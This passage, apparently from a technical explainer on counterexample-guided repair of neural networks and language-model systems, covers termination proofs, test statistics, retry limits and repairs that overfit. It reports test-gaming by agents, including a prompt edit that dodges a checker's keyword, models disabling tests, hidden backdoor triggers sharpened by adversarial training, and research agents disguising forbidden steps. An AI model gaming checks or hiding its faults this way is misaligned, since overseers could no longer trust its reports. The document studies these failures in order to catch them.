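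If the loop ends, its result is also the best possible repair by the chosen measure. The final weights were the best of those that handle the stored cases correctly, and enforcing the rest of the rule can only remove options. This assumes that the repair step finds the best weights, which ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee.

### Why linear models are safe

Suppose a linear model has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and its score is 2 − 3*a* + *b*. A negative score breaks the rule. The score changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so its lowest value on this square occurs at a corner. The scores at the four corners are 2, 3, −1 and 0, so the worst violation is at *a* = 1, *b* = 0.

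Repair changes the numbers in the formula, which may move the worst violation to another corner. Once the verifier has returned a corner, every later repair must satisfy the rule there. If the verifier returns that corner again, the lowest score anywhere is not negative, so no violation is left. Because there are only four corners, the fifth check at the latest comes back clean.

The same argument works for a single neuron. If only one input changes, the neuron's output either never falls or never rises as that input grows. Starting from any worst violation, we can therefore move each input in turn to one end of its range without raising the score, until we reach a corner that is just as bad.

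The proof gives no useful limit on how long the loop can run, because a box has 2ⁿ corners for *n* inputs. That is 32 corners for the five inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, but about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a small image of a digit.

When there are few corners, engineers can skip the search. Boetius and colleagues did this for 100 linear models that predict where a record lies in a database. Each model has one input, so each part of the rule has only two corners, and a solver can handle them all at once. When predictions had to be within 100 positions of the right one, this calculation repaired 72% of the models, compared with 58% for SpecRepair and 30% for Ouroboros, an older method that retrains on counterexamples. The calculation is exact apart from a small safety margin, so no method could have made the other 28% meet the rule with that margin.

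A network with hidden layers can have its worst violation inside the input set rather than at a corner. For example, the output max(0, *x* − *c*) + max(0, *c* − *x*) is lowest at *x* = *c*, so a repair that changes *c* moves the lowest point. It could move to infinitely many places, so counting corners no longer proves that the loop ends.

### A loop that runs away

Boetius and colleagues show with a small example that the loop can run forever when the inputs are unbounded. Their network has one adjustable number θ and two outputs, max(0, −θ) and max(0, θ − *x*). The outputs must sum to at least 1 for every number *x*, and the repair step minimizes the first output.

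Suppose θ starts at 1. For *x* = 1 both outputs are 0, which breaks the rule. Raising θ to 2 fixes this case and keeps the first output at 0, but then *x* = 2 breaks the rule. The repair step raises θ to 3, the verifier returns *x* = 3, and so on. No positive θ works for every *x*. The correct repair is θ = −1, which makes the first output 1 for every *x*, but each round moves θ further from that value.

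If *x* could not exceed 10, the loop would stop by the time θ reached 11. A limit on the inputs rules out this kind of non-termination, so the example does not settle whether the loop always stops when inputs are bounded.

### Endless small corrections

The search can also run forever inside a bounded set with an early-exit verifier, which may return any violation. Boetius and colleagues prove this with a model that outputs θ − *x* for *x* between 0 and 1. The output must never be negative, and the repair step keeps θ as close to 0 as it can, so the right answer is θ = 1.

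The loop starts at θ = 0, where every positive *x* is a counterexample. The verifier might return 1/6. The repair step raises θ to exactly 1/6, since that is the smallest change that works.

| Round | Counterexample | New θ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 1/20 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/30 |

In round *N* the verifier returns 1/2 − 1/(*N* + 2). Each input is a real violation and each repair fixes it, but θ never gets past 1/2. A verifier that searches for the worst violation returns *x* = 1 in the first round. The repair step then sets θ to 1, and the loop ends after one repair.

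In practice, the early-exit verifier did better. With a limit of three hours per repair, repair using it succeeded on all 34 aircraft networks, while repair using the verifier that searches for the worst violation ran out of time on six. On the digit network, the success rates were 100% and 96%, respectively. Boetius and colleagues never saw an unusually high number of rounds with either verifier. Repairs failed because time ran out or because the repair step could not remove the stored counterexamples.

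They leave open why the loop ends so reliably in practice. One likely reason is that their repair method enforces a slightly stricter condition than the rule. In the example, suppose each repair must leave an output of at least 0.01 on every stored case. After eight rounds θ is 0.41, and the next input in the series, 9/22 (about 0.409), is no longer a violation, so the verifier has to search elsewhere. Each new counterexample must be more than 0.01 above the last one, so at most 100 of them fit between 0 and 1.

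The same reasoning applies to a network whose output can't change faster than some fixed rate, whatever weights the repair produces. Each new violation must then lie some minimum distance from every stored case, and a bounded set has room for only finitely many such points. But with five inputs and about 100 distinguishable positions along each, there could be 10 billion of them. The reasoning also requires every repair step to succeed.

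### What later work has settled

None of the later work covered here settles whether the loop must end for ordinary networks with bounded inputs. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the loop to systems that learn by trial and error. It guarantees only that, with a verifier, the loop produces a safe policy if it ends.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using a simpler kind of system. Its controllers divide all possible situations into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. A repair replaces the action in some cells with another from a finite list. Kresse and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends.

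The procedure also deals with mistakes that become visible too late to correct. For example, a car may approach an obstacle so fast that braking can no longer prevent a collision. If the procedure finds no safe action at that moment, it goes back one step and searches again, requiring safety for one step longer. If it reaches the starting situation without finding a safe course, it returns "unknown". The procedure is therefore guaranteed to end, but not to produce a repaired controller.

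### How hard repair is to compute

A loop that is guaranteed to end could still take too long to be useful. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies how hard it is to decide whether a repair exists, meaning a change to at most *k* weights that makes a network obey a rule on every input the rule covers.

Verification, which keeps the weights fixed, is co-NP-complete for common networks whose neurons output either 0 or their weighted input. A counterexample is quick to check, but no known method finds one or rules one out quickly in every case. Repair is at least as hard, because repair with *k* = 0 is the same problem as verification.

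The repair problem is to decide whether some choice of new weights makes the output acceptable for every input. Wurm shows that this problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ if each changed weight must come from a finite list of values. Checking even one proposed repair means solving a full verification problem. If the weights can be any real numbers in a permitted range, he places the repair problem in a different class, ∃∀ℝ, because unknown weights in successive layers are multiplied together. Verification has no such products because all the weights are known.

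Both results are upper bounds, so they show only that repair is no harder than the hardest problems in each class. Wurm conjectures that it is equally hard but hasn't proved it.

Repair tools usually search among continuous values and then round the result, because computers store weights with limited precision. Suppose a repair works only if a certain weight lies between 0.30 and 0.40, and the deployed system stores weights in steps of 0.25. A continuous search will find a repair, but the nearest stored values, 0.25 and 0.50, both fail. Engineers therefore have to verify the rounded network, since a proof for the unrounded one does not cover it.

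The loop must end if the weights have finitely many possible settings and every repair satisfies all the stored cases, because each counterexample then permanently rules out the current weights. CEGIS must likewise end when a program has finitely many inputs. The limit this places on the number of repairs is of little practical use, since even ten weights with 256 possible values each allow about 10²⁴ combinations.

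### Three kinds of clean pass

When the final test finds no violation, the result can support three quite different claims.

| Final test | What a clean result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier covers the whole input set | No input in the set breaks the formula | Inputs outside the set, and errors in the formula |
| The system passes every case in the regression set | The system passed those cases | All other cases |
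| The system passes fresh cases drawn at random | Failures are probably rarer than some limit | Which inputs still fail, and whether future inputs will be similar |

A verifier can't try infinitely many inputs, so it calculates bounds on the output over whole ranges of inputs. Suppose a network outputs max(0, *x*) + max(0, 1 − *x*) − 0.8 for *x* between 0 and 1, and the output must be positive. Each of the first two terms is at least 0 over the full range, which guarantees only that the output is at least −0.8. This bound neither proves nor disproves that the output is always positive.

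The verifier then splits the range into eight equal parts. For *x* between 0 and 1/8, the second term is at least 7/8, so the output is at least 0.075. The other seven parts give the same limit, so eight short calculations prove the rule for every *x*. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, warns that ordinary random sampling of training and test data is not enough when a rule must hold everywhere, because even occasional errors are then unacceptable.

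A proof covers only the exact statement checked. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) reports a test on a network with 16 hidden neurons. The tool proved that a measure of the network's error stayed below 0.3 for every input in the set. When the researchers lowered the limit to 0.27, the tool found a counterexample within 22 seconds. Someone who remembered only that the network was "verified" could easily expect more accuracy than the tool had proved.

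A system can be safe even if the proof fails, since the violation may be spurious, as in CEGAR. Kresse and colleagues' tool can reject a safe controller because of an unsafe situation the controller never reaches.

**Correctness on the regression set.** Castle and Rubeck state a theorem about what their automatic test proves. The regression set consists of pairs (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*), each an input with its approved output. For each input, the program *H* produces *H*(*xᵢ*), and two checks examine it. The replay check *P* tests whether the output brings about the required result. The comparison *C* tests whether it agrees with the approved output on the details that the policy cares about. If the test passes, then for every pair:

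*P*(*xᵢ*, *H*(*xᵢ*)) = true and *C*(*yᵢ*, *H*(*xᵢ*)) = true

The proof is short because the test runs exactly these checks on exactly these pairs. The theorem doesn't cover archived cases outside the regression set, details that the checks ignore, or the future behaviour of a language model. If a check has a bug or an approved output is wrong, the program can pass and still be wrong. Castle and Rubeck also exclude their separate review against the written policy from the theorem, since a person or a model makes that judgement.

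Passing all 12 regression cases shows that the telephone company's assistant gave acceptable replies to those 12 requests in that test. Because its replies vary, it could still give an unacceptable reply the next time someone sends one of the same requests.

Methods that calculate new weights can give a stronger result on a finite list of cases. *WARP* (2026), which repairs transformers, guarantees that the correct answer to every listed case beats the alternatives by a chosen margin if its calculation converges within a fixed number of rounds. Each round relies on an approximation, so the method checks the finished network directly. The guarantee covers only the listed cases.

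Fresh cases can support a claim about untested requests. The formula used earlier for reruns of one request also works for a random sample of requests. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance that 60 of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, and lower when *p* is higher. After 60 clean cases, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 4.9%.

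The calculation holds only if the engineers did not use the 60 cases in the repair. If they had used them as examples, the new system might handle only those requests correctly, and it would pass however often it failed on others. Even a little reuse weakens the claim. Suppose the engineers test ten candidates on 60 cases each and install the first one that passes. If every candidate fails on 5% of requests, each has a 4.6% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 38%, assuming their results are independent.

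The cases must also resemble the requests the claim covers. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) makes the same distinction between hard guarantees, which come from limits calculated over whole regions, and probabilistic guarantees, which come from samples.

A limit of 4.9% may be too loose to show that a repair worked. In the earlier calculation, 5% of requests resembled the 20 August request, and the original assistant got 90% of those wrong. Its overall failure rate was therefore 4.5%, so it would have passed a test of 60 random requests about 6% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% requires 299 clean cases, as with the reruns, and lowering it to 0.1% requires 2,995.

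It can learn more from 60 cases by drawing them only from requests like the one from 20 August. The 4.9% limit then applies to that group, which makes up 5% of all requests, so failures of this kind affect fewer than 0.25% of the total. With the new retriever, the original request still fails 20% of the time. If the rest of the group fails as often, 60 such requests would almost certainly include at least one failure.

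### How many repair attempts are worth making

Software that asks a language model for repairs usually stops after a fixed number of attempts, often three or five. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such limits make sense. The study ran six set-ups: a plain dialogue with a model, plus four existing tools, one of them in two versions. The tasks were to write code, write tests or translate code into another language. Each set-up used three low-cost models (Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini) and allowed up to ten repairs after the first answer.

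The table gives the average improvement from each repair, relative to the share of tasks completed before it. For example, a repair that raises the share from 50% to 55% is a 10% improvement. The last column is a rough estimate of how much of the total gain from ten repairs came from the first three, calculated by compounding the averages.

| Set-up | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 | Repair 10 | Gain after 3 |
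|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialogue | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 77% |
| INTERVENOR | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 67% |
| CASCADE | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests shown at the start | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests not shown at the start | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 97% |
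| LDB | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 96% |

Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four repairs produce most of the achievable gain and that improvements fall to nearly zero after five to seven. This holds well for four of the six set-ups. For INTERVENOR and the plain dialogue, stopping after three repairs would have lost between a quarter and a third of the gain, by the rough estimate.

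The largest number in the table, 871.4%, is so high because the model in that version of OpenCodeInterpreter first learns about the tests from the report of its failure. The first repair therefore gives it information that the other version had from the start. For the same tool, the three models also produced curves of similar shape, even when they began at very different levels. Kiecker and colleagues infer that the feedback and the design of the loop matter more than the choice of model.

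The study has clear limits. The researchers didn't repeat every run, they used inexpensive models, and they didn't require each repair to preserve the earlier fixes. They also measured how much repeated repair helps but didn't compare it with asking for a completely new answer.

*Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) makes that comparison for mathematical proofs in Lean 4, a system that checks every step of a proof by computer. Repairing proofs after an error message solved more problems than generating new ones for a similar amount of time. The first repair attempt produced 84% to 96% of the gain from three attempts. In a few settings repair did worse because it spent time on failed corrections that would have been better spent on new proofs.

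Each round of repair can fix fewer tasks than the last even if the model isn't getting worse, because the easy tasks tend to be fixed first. Suppose 100 tasks have failed, and each repair attempt has a 70% chance of success on half of them and a 2% chance on the other half. The first round would fix about 36 tasks, the second 11 or 12, the third 4 and the fourth 2, although the chances for each task never change. By then nearly all the remaining tasks are hard ones, and more attempts of the same sort will rarely help.

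### Rules for stopping

These numbers support limiting a language model to about four repair attempts per failure. After that, the engineers should start again from the last good version, give the model better feedback, allow changes to another module, or ask a person.

The limit should apply to each failure, not to the whole loop. Each new counterexample is a new task, so a loop may need many rounds even when every repair works on the first try. The bit-reversal program described earlier took 59 rounds, and one of the planning programs by Pereira and colleagues passed only after ten revisions. Castle and Rubeck's software first stopped at an arbitrary limit of 24 repairs. When they continued the run, the program passed all eight accepted cases.

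Engineers can also use the pattern of counterexamples to decide when to intervene. If each new one lies only slightly beyond the last, as in the series 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, they should have the verifier find the worst violation or require a larger safety margin. If the inputs and weights grow without limit, the specification probably needs a realistic range for its inputs. If repairing one case keeps breaking another, and vice versa, the permitted changes may be unable to satisfy both, or the rules behind the two cases may conflict. An exact solver can sometimes prove that no permitted repair exists, in which case engineers should stop the loop.

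When a loop reaches its limit without a clean pass, the candidate is unfinished, and reaching the limit is no evidence that the system works. The engineers can keep the old version in service, hand the affected requests to staff, or openly accept the remaining failures.

The engineers should also decide on the final test before they see any results. If they keep drawing batches of 60 requests until one comes back clean, the 95% confidence no longer applies. An assistant that fails on only 1% of the requests in question would still have a 45% chance of failing the 60-request test. The company could instead test 93 requests and allow one failure. This gives nearly the same limit on the failure rate, about 5%, and raises that assistant's chance of passing from 55% to 76%. If a candidate doesn't pass, the failing requests go into the archive, and the next candidate needs a new set of test requests.

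## Repairs that fit only the known counterexamples

Each candidate repair needs new test requests because it can pass every case used to make it and still leave the fault in place. Researchers call this overfitting. Many different changes can make two stored cases come out right, but only some of them correct the underlying fault.

### Four ways to pass without fixing the fault

The telephone company has a new retriever, but its date reader still reads the month first. Suppose a coding agent has to repair the assistant until it handles two stored requests correctly. One is the 20 August request, which gives the purchase date as 07/06. The other is from the customer who bought her phone on 8 July, written as 08/07.

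The agent could memorise the two cases by adding a table to the code, so that the assistant sends the approved refusal whenever a request matches one of them word for word. A customer with the same purchase who words her question differently would still get the wrong promise.

A narrow exception would also fix the known counterexamples. The date reader would read 07/06 and 08/07 with the day first and every other date as before. Swapping day and month changes the meaning of 132 dates in a year, and this patch would correct two of them. The date reader would still read a purchase of 8 May, written 08/05, as 5 August. On 20 August that purchase would be 104 days old but appear to be 15 days old, so the assistant would promise a refund.

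The agent could instead exploit the automatic test. Suppose the test counts a reply as a forbidden promise only if it contains the word "refund". The agent adds a line to the prompt telling the language model to avoid that word. The assistant then writes, "We'll return the full price to your card", which passes the test but still promises a refund.

Finally, a retrained model can learn to recognise the test. The stored requests run on a test copy of the customer database, where every customer number starts with 999. The company retrains the language model on these requests, all of which call for a refusal, and the model learns to refuse customers whose number starts with 999. Real customers have other numbers, so the model makes them the same promises as before. Nobody planned this result, which arose because the customer number predicted the right answer in the training cases as well as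 the purchase date did.

### Patches for ordinary programs

Researchers first measured the problem in automated program repair, where a tool changes a faulty program until it passes a given set of tests. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues tested two repair tools on faulty programs that students had submitted in a beginners' C course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor had written one from the assignment, and a tool had generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a model solution. The repair tools tried to fix each program using the instructor's tests, and the researchers ran the second set on every patch that passed them all. For each tool, the median patch passed 75% of the second set.

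The tools were more likely to worsen than improve a program that already passed most of its tests. Tests that covered more of the program led to better patches. Making the patches smaller did not reduce overfitting. The students' own corrections overfitted about as much as the tools' patches.

Patches written by language models show the same gap. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) used 449 reported problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model wrote a patch and, separately, a test based on the problem description. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed their generated test, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the hidden tests that came with the developers' fix. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed (33.0%).

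The researchers then ran a repair loop on the 220 Claude patches that had failed their generated test. The model saw the test and the error log and could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. After the loop, 22 patches passed the generated test, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. These problems were harder, and some of the generated tests may have been wrong, so other loops may do better. Hiding the test and telling the model only whether its patch had passed did not help much, as 13 of the 18 patches that passed still failed the hidden tests.

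When the model could work directly from the developers' tests, 13 of the 223 patches that passed them still broke something else. Ahmed and colleagues also cite work by Baker and others in which reinforcement learning led coding models to disable tests instead of correcting the code.

Wrong patches can also pass tests that the model never saw. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 11,041 patches by 30 leading coding agents, all of which had passed the tests of a 500-problem benchmark. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one problem, a program has to pass on a database password as text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. These patches were incomplete in a way the test did not check, rather than fitted to the test. Language models helped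 to write the stronger tests, so some of the rejections may be mistaken, although the researchers loosened tests that required details of the official fix.

One well-chosen case can expose many wrong repairs. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that need repair after an update to the software they run on. They had language models write complete new versions. A check with typical inputs accepted more than half of the wrong versions that ran without an error message. The researchers then added one unusual input from the published note describing the update.

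| Model that wrote the repair | Wrong programs accepted with typical inputs | With one added edge case |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest of these models, wrote few wrong programs, so its figures are less certain. Still, they suggest that obvious tests are less likely to catch a stronger model's mistakes.

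*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that better testing can never fully remove the problem, because without a full specification, tests check only part of what "correct" means. No procedure can therefore always tell a general repair from a narrow one, but testing could still catch most of the narrow ones, as the single edge case did for two of the three models.

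### Training that sharpens a trigger

A retrained model can overfit in a way that makes the remaining fault harder to find. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) on language models with hidden triggers for malicious behaviour. The behaviour could survive both standard safety training and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger better, which hid the behaviour more effectively and made the model appear safe in tests.

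Suppose a telephone company's assistant promises any refund a customer requests if the message contains "as agreed" or "by phone". Engineers find failures where only one of these phrases appears and train the model on them. Afterwards, only the full phrase "as agreed by phone" triggers these promises. The assistant fails less often, but the remaining failure is harder to find.

The later repairs by Nusrat and Nusrat and by Sun and colleagues handled hidden triggers better, but in much smaller networks. They also relied on a lot of labelled data or a clean version of the network, and developers of a large language model may have neither.

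Consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer with and without pressure from the user, can also reinforce a bad tendency the model already has. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites this finding from Africa and Mani (2026).

### Evidence that repairs can generalise

The same study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner provides strong evidence that a repair can work on cases that were not used to make it. They had AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small language models. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores on public benchmarks, and repeated this for up to 48 hours. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. They did not know that one particular additional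 benchmark would be the withheld test.

| Failure | What counted as the failure | Withheld test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth | False assumptions and pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | An unseen family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Following an instruction hidden in data or tool output | An agent that uses tools |
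| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | Unseen text-based games |
| Deception | Stating something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | Checks of whether summaries match their sources |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group drive the content | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
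| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information where it should not | Cases under the EU's data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently instead of signalling what it does not know | Science questions |

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, raising a result from 0.5 to 0.8 out of 1 scores 60%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not do well by fitting a single benchmark.

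The top-ranked method beat the original model on the withheld test for all ten failures. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception. The repairs also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers then ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents new scenarios to provoke the failure and another scores the result. The repaired models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so any blind spot it has would affect both roles.

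These results come from withheld tests that covered new situations but had to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents worked on. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner treat lying on instruction as a separate mechanism, so the deception test does not show whether the repair also prevents it.

Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal. When one team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning the model got worse on the second. Methods from three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had almost no effect, on average, on benchmarks the teams had not seen. Some of these methods scored well by making the model refuse almost everything. In the worst case, it complied with only 6% of harmless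 requests. A separate test for excessive refusal ruled out these methods, which the checker would otherwise have rewarded.

Further optimisation brought smaller gains in the audits. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. For prompt injection, a method near the bottom of the ranking scored 7.8, one near the middle 2.5, and the winner 2.1. For deception, the corresponding scores were 8.1, 5.4 and 5.7. Chen, Wen and Kirchner audited only four methods for each of these two failures. One explanation they offer is that later gains on the benchmarks no longer correspond to anything the audit measures.

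They looked for side effects with 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 maths problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions about the form of the answer. Knowledge scores held steady or rose after eight of the ten repairs. Maths scores fell by 10 points after the repair for reward hacking and by 5 after the repair for social bias. Instruction-following scores fell after all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

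The procedure rejected a method only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points, depending on the model, so it accepted all of these. Any one drop could be chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why all ten scores fell. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The paper claims only that the methods largely preserve general capability.

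The paper's title also limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, a qualifier missing from the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The limit matters because the agents could improve only what a benchmark already measured. The researchers also did not test whether the repairs last through extensive further training on other tasks.

### Checking a repair before accepting it

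Withheld cases from the same rule can quickly expose a memorised answer or a narrow exception. Someone other than the repairer should write them from the policy rather than from the stored failures. For the refund rule, they would include purchases 30 and 31 days old, dates in both formats, and customers who are entitled to a refund. Even a careful repair can fail many of these cases. In CatSynth, the programs that passed every accepted case still failed four to seven of the 21 withheld ones.

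A language model can help write these edge cases. In another part of their study, Chen, Zhu and colleagues used repairs assembled from a fixed list of code fragments, so that they could test every combination. When they tested only typical inputs, 41.0% of the wrong repairs passed. Adding one edge case written by the researchers cut this to 6.5%. Adding up to three inputs written by a language model instead cut it to 7.0%. The model saw only the update note and the visible requirements.

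The repairer should not be told the results on individual withheld cases either, since Ahmed and colleagues' models overfitted to tests even when they saw only the verdicts. Withheld cases do not cover any part of the rule that their writer also overlooked. If they use the same checker and database as the stored cases, they also fail to catch the promise to "return the full price to your card" and the model that looks for customer numbers starting with 999.

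Variants of the minimal reproduction, like those that ProbeAgent builds, test the suspected fault more closely. The engineers can vary the wording, the customer number and the exact date. The purchase with its date written as 08/05 would expose the narrow exception, and an ordinary customer number would expose the model that recognises the test. The engineers can also change a detail that should reverse the answer. A purchase made on 5 August, with its date written as 05/08, qualifies for a refund on 20 August, so an assistant that refuses everyone would fail.

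Familiar details in a program can substantially affect how well a model repairs it. *Evaluating the Generalizability of LLMs in Automated Program Repair* (2025) reports a test of 11 language models on a well-known collection of faulty programs. The models produced 49% fewer correct patches on average after the researchers rewrote the programs without changing the faults.

A variant is informative only if the old system fails it and a correct system would pass. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) applies this standard to tests written by language models, running each test on the faulty program and on the developers' corrected version. The telephone company has no correct assistant to compare against, so a person has to confirm the right answer. Variants miss cues that nobody thought to change. They also miss failures that break the rule for a different reason, such as a second outdated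 page that the retriever still returns.

The engineers should also search the repaired system for new counterexamples, because the stored ones came from a search of the system before the repair. For a network, they can run the verifier or falsifier again. For the assistant, staff or another model can try to obtain refunds that the policy forbids. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (2026) calls such methods dynamic, because they run the patched program on additional tests to look for a new counterexample.

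Yu and colleagues also use wrong repairs to improve the tests. They have a language model write plausible but incorrect patches that pass the existing tests, then write new tests that reject them. The telephone company could likewise run its test set on the four bad repairs described above. If any of them passes, the test set needs another case or a better checker.

A fresh search can miss counterexamples, so finding none does not prove that a repair works. Nafis (2026) points out in *Decided or Open?* that a test can show that a patch is wrong but never that it is right. A reported failure can also be mistaken. Nafis looked at archived test results for model-written patches identical to the developers' own fix, which should always pass. On the same set of bugs, the archive recorded failures for 33.5% of GPT-4's identical patches and 2.5% of another model's. The engineers can detect some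 such errors by running a correct staff-written reply through the same checker.

Reading the change can reveal a bad repair even if no one has found an input that exposes it. A reviewer would probably notice a table with two stored requests, the dates 07/06 and 08/07 in the code, or an instruction to avoid the word "refund". Lines that no test has run deserve closer attention. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, the generated test ran all the changed lines in the median good patch but less than 80% of them in the median overfitted one. The averages were closer, at 95% and 90%, so this measure alone cannot separate good patches from bad ones.

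Reviewers can miss omissions and convincing mistakes. A reviewer could easily overlook the missing password conversion, and the weights of a retrained model are hard to read. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could look compelling and still contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice.

Some repairers also try to mislead the reviewer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that their agents proposed. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a lucky score, in ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it disguised a forbidden step. Some attempts combined these. Only one, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three of its ranking. The count includes only cheating that the monitoring models detected.

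A withheld case also stops being an independent test once its result has led the engineers to reject a candidate or choose between two, because it has then influenced the repair. They should move it to the archive, where it can join the regression set, and write a new one to replace it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed the same reasoning. They had used the withheld benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit, so they no longer counted it as an independent test for that choice and relied on Petri instead.

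Replacing the cases takes work. At 60 per final test, four releases a year would require 240 new requests. Replacing them does not help if the old and new cases miss the same kinds of failure, which is likely when the same person writes both. It also makes results harder to compare, since a new candidate may pass more cases only because the latest batch is easier. The engineers can check for this by also running the previous implementation on the new batch.
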